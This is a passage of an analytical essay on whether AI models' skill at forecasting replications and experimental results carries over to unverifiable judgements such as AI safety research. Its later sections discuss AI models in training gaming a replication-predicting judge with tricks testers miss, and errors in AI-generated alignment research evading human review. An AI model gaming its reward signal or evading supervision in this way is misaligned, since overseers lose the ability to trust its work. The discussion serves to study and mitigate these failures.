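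Replications are slow, however, and AI models soon become outdated. The cancer project ran from 2013 to 2020, and a model that entered a test of that length would be obsolete by the time the results came in. Organisers could partly avoid this by keeping finished results secret and publishing them in batches. Each new model could then forecast the claims in the next unpublished batch. The experts' forecasts would already be on file, so the organisers could score the new model against them immediately.

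## Does skill at predicting replications carry over to other judgements?

Suppose that an AI system passes a fair test and predicts replications better than experts do. People would then want to use it on questions that no replication can settle, such as whether a theory explains its evidence or whether a new AI system is safe to release. Their argument would go like this:

1. The system judges better than experts where the outcomes are known.
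2. The same ability is at work where the outcomes are not known.
3. So the system's verdicts there deserve more trust than the experts' verdicts.

No system has clearly satisfied the first premise in a blind competition, and even if one does, the second could still be false. Vu and Faridani's formula predicts replications about as well as prediction markets do, using little more than the original test statistics. If someone improved it until it beat the experts, it would satisfy the first premise and still be useless for assessing a theory. An AI system that reads whole papers may have a broader ability, but its replication score can't show that, so the evidence has to come from other tasks.

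### Predicting results in other fields

AI systems have done best relative to experts on BrainBench, a 2024 neuroscience test. Each question pairs a published abstract with a copy whose results have been altered, and the task is to pick the original. Language models chose correctly 81.4% of the time and human experts 63.4%. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries*, notes how hard it has become for people to combine the findings of such a large literature. A model trained on much of that literature would have an advantage.

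But the right answer in BrainBench is whatever the paper reported. If the finding was a fluke, a model gets credit for predicting the fluke. Skill at predicting what neuroscientists publish could even make a model worse at spotting which of their results won't replicate.

The models' lead over experts was much smaller in a test covering other sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. About 60% of the questions require a number or a written answer rather than a multiple-choice one. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro came top of Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard with 25.3%. The format explains much of the drop from BrainBench's 81%, since random guessing would score 50% there, but it doesn't explain why the lead over experts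 shrank from 18 points to about five for the best of the 15 models.

The experts were also much better at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts and the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' overall score implies that they gave the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions, but a laboratory could have acted on those predictions. The models' own ratings would not have helped the laboratory pick out their correct predictions, but the experts' ratings would have, because the models were more accurate on questions the experts considered predictable.

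This matters for the third premise because when nobody can check the verdicts, a user has to rely on the judge's own confidence. On SciPredict, the models' confidence was nearly useless for judging whether they were right. Those models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Results were more favourable for social science experiments. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 in unpublished studies that could not have been in the model's training data. A later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts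 across 469 effects, but systematically overestimated their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

This exaggeration doesn't affect a correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, but it does affect replication forecasts. Suppose a replication has a 50% chance of detecting an effect. A forecaster who believed the effect was twice its true size would put the chance at 97.5%.

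A high correlation can also come from the easy part of a question. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 24 effects of showing anger at work on how people rate a man or woman. Its pooled predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for 119 researchers. Most of this correlation came from predicting how the effects differed between the six characteristics that people rated, such as warmth and dominance. On the study's main question, whether anger harms women more than men, the researchers expected much more gender bias than the data showed.

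GPT-4's success also varied with the type of finding. *The AI interviewer* cites work in which GPT-4 stood in for the participants in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

AI research is a convenient place to study transfer because experiments are quick and researchers can run many similar ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 past comparisons with a tool for finding relevant papers. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, it was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. The difference is only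 seven pairs, so luck could explain it.

The effect of the training is clearer, since the full test had 1,585 pairs. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training and 77% after it. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, because a model got credit only if it gave the right answer with the two ideas in both orders, and guessing at random each time would earn credit on only 25% of pairs. Still, most of the system's skill came from training on this particular task rather than from general ability.

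In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether records of experiments from some projects help a model predict results in another. They used five projects for training small language models. They gave Claude Opus 5 the records of 244 experiments from four projects and asked it to predict the results of changes to the fifth. The average rank correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.63 without the records to 0.73 with them, and the correlation improved in all five projects.

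This is good evidence of transfer, but only between similar projects. All five trained the same kind of model and measured success in the same way. Even then, predictions based on similarity could be wrong. A simple method that copied the results of the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model during training, would improve a project called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse, because Nanochat already used Muon and the other projects' gains had come from switching to it. Moving a judge from psychology to health behaviour may be a similarly small change, but moving it to the safety of AI systems is a much larger one.

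Skill can also vary a lot between neighbouring tasks. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models could predict the effects of 288 changes on the scores of machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the results (R²). Its R² was 94% on a task about toxic comments but 39% on one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 81% on one task to 2% on another. Some of this spread is noise, because each task had only about 35 usable changes, but a user who had tested GPT-6 Astra only on its best task would have greatly overestimated its skill on its worst.

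Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. They reached this by fitting a line to the predictions as a function of the results, and for Opus 5.5 the line had a slope of 0.61. Someone deciding which experiment to run has the prediction and wants to know the result, so the line needs to go the other way. Its slope is then

R² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain, the real gain is on average about four-fifths as large. The other four models also exaggerated by this measure, as GPT-4 did in social science. A judge's biases may carry over to new tasks at least as readily as its skill.

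### Predicting a result and judging the evidence for it

All these tests ask what will happen. A reviewer has to decide how strongly a study supports its claim, which is a different question. Bayes' rule separates the two:

odds after the study = odds before the study × strength of the evidence

The strength of a study's evidence is how many times more likely its results are if the claim is true than if it is false. A forecaster needs only the final odds that the claim is true, and can get them right from background knowledge alone.

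| | Chance before the study | Strength of the evidence | Chance after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious claim, worthless study | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Surprising claim, strong study | 10% | 20 | 69% |

A good forecaster will rate the first claim as more likely to replicate, but a good reviewer will prefer the second study because it is the only one from which anybody learned anything. The problem is even sharper in mathematics, where a theorem may be true although the submitted proof is wrong. A referee who accepts the proof because the theorem is probably true has not checked the proof.

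A tester could measure the two skills separately by asking for two forecasts, one from the claim alone and one after the judge has read the paper. In the second row, a move from 10% to 69% would mean the judge considered the evidence 20 times more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The tester could then swap in a version of the paper with a broken method and see whether the second forecast falls back towards the first. The blind competitions collected only final forecasts, so we can't tell from them how much of a team's skill came from assessing the study.

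There is some direct evidence that skill at predicting replications and skill at other research judgements don't always go together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight AI research problems. The models and the experts chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, needing less than half as much computing time as the best expert to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

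Although the models competed with experts at research as a whole, they were worse at telling real effects from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Jaffe and Sherburn base this comparison on the transcripts they reviewed rather than on a separate score, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But it is relevant here because a reviewer of an unreliable study also has to tell real effects from noise.

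### Tasks on which nobody knows the answer

The second premise matters most in AI safety, because some developers hope that AI systems will take over much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could go badly wrong even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

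One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a future system. Researchers can't safely release a powerful AI system just to see whether it causes a disaster, so they rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and must judge how much those measures reveal. Another is combining many findings into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a system is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they are worthless without it, the probability is

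0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%

The combined estimate would be wrong by a factor of about fifty even if each paper were sound on its own. Tests that score replication forecasts one claim at a time don't measure the ability to catch such an error. A tester could begin to measure it by asking for the probability that several related claims all replicate.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that no person would think to look for. In physics, later experiments usually expose errors of judgement. In psychology this happened slowly, and it took large replication projects to show how many findings were weak. With a dangerous AI system, the first clear evidence of an error might be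 the disaster it causes.

Bowkis and colleagues see two options. Developers can train a system on tasks with checkable answers and hope that its ability generalises, or they can improve supervision, for instance by breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. Replication forecasting would be a training task of the first kind. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which developers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it will become good at designing better ones. They object that nobody can measure whether the ability has carried over without some way of checking the harder task. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, training on them may not help.

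Human experts face the same objection, since nobody has verified their judgement on these tasks either. Bowkis and colleagues think it is poor. If they are right, an AI judge would not have to be good to be the better choice. But experts' weaknesses are familiar, while an AI system could do well on every checkable task and then fail in a way nobody anticipated.

Researchers can partly test whether the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ended, and on tasks that specialists can check but other people can't. A team could train a judge on replications, test it on problems like these, and measure how quickly its advantage shrinks as the problems become less like replications. A judge that kept its advantage across several increasingly different sets of problems would deserve more trust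 on the next set.

AI safety researchers have also studied how human science rewards people for finding truths that nobody knew beforehand. The most direct way is through outcomes, such as the results of experiments and replications. These reward people for being right but not for telling anyone else, and much of philosophy is never tested by experiment. Peer review rewards work that other specialists approve of, much as AI training can reward a model for pleasing a grader. It has the same weakness as that training, because researchers can learn to produce what reviewers like without finding out what is true. Many of the psychology findings that later failed to replicate probably arose this way.

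Investors pay for good ideas before they are proven, because they bet on how things will turn out. An AI version would train forecasters on real outcomes, then reward another system for ideas that change their forecasts. This would extend the use of real outcomes to claims nobody has tested yet, but someone would still have to test some of those claims eventually.

### Writing for the judge

Researchers initially train and score a replication predictor on real replications. Once a journal uses it to choose papers, or a developer uses it to reward an AI system that writes them, it works more like a peer reviewer. Authors then gain from a high forecast whether or not the study would replicate. No published study seems to have measured what happens when a replication predictor is used this way, so this concern rests on argument.

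A judge might rely on confident wording, which Herzenstein and colleagues linked to successful replication. Suppose half of all papers sound confident, and 60% of those replicate, compared with 40% of the rest. A judge that used only this cue would have an AUC of 0.60. If a journal adopted the judge, every author would soon sound confident. The judge would then give every paper the same 60% chance of replicating, so its AUC would fall to 0.50. Only 50% of the papers would replicate, as before, because the studies themselves would not have changed.

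Other cues are harder to fake. If the judge favours large samples, researchers can raise their scores by recruiting more people, which also makes a true effect more likely to replicate. Filtering papers this way could improve research, provided the judge can tell real samples from invented ones.

Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to reward AI models that generate research ideas. They tested it for shallow preferences, for example by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and found it fairly robust. But the people who wrote those ideas were not trying to score well on the system. A model in training may try millions of variations and keep whatever scores well, including tricks that no tester thought of. Using the system to choose the best of a few honest proposals is much safer, because nobody has written them to exploit its mistakes.

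Rewarding papers only for their chance of replicating would be a mistake even if nobody could fool the judge, because the safest way to get a high forecast is to test something everyone already believes. A journal that published the papers with the highest forecasts would fill up with obvious claims and worthless studies like the one in the first row of the table. Rewarding the change in the forecast would favour informative studies, but it would also reward authors for being persuasive.

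Random replications would remove the incentive to fool the judge. Suppose the judge forecasts a probability p for each paper, and a fraction t of the papers, chosen at random, get a replication with outcome o (1 for success, 0 for failure). The author's reward is

- p, if nobody replicates the study;
- p + (o − p)/t, if somebody does.

The average reward is then p + t × (o − p)/t = o, the same as if every study had a replication. If the judge gives a study an 80% chance of replicating, its true chance is 30% and one study in ten is tested, the author receives 0.8 when there is no test, 2.8 after a success and −7.2 after a failure. The average is 0.3, which matches the true chance, so the author gains nothing from the inflated forecast.

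Journals could hardly impose such penalties on people, but developers can give an AI system a negative reward. The judge's forecasts would still be useful, because accurate forecasts keep the corrections small. But the method fails if t is zero, and many of the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues have no safe test.
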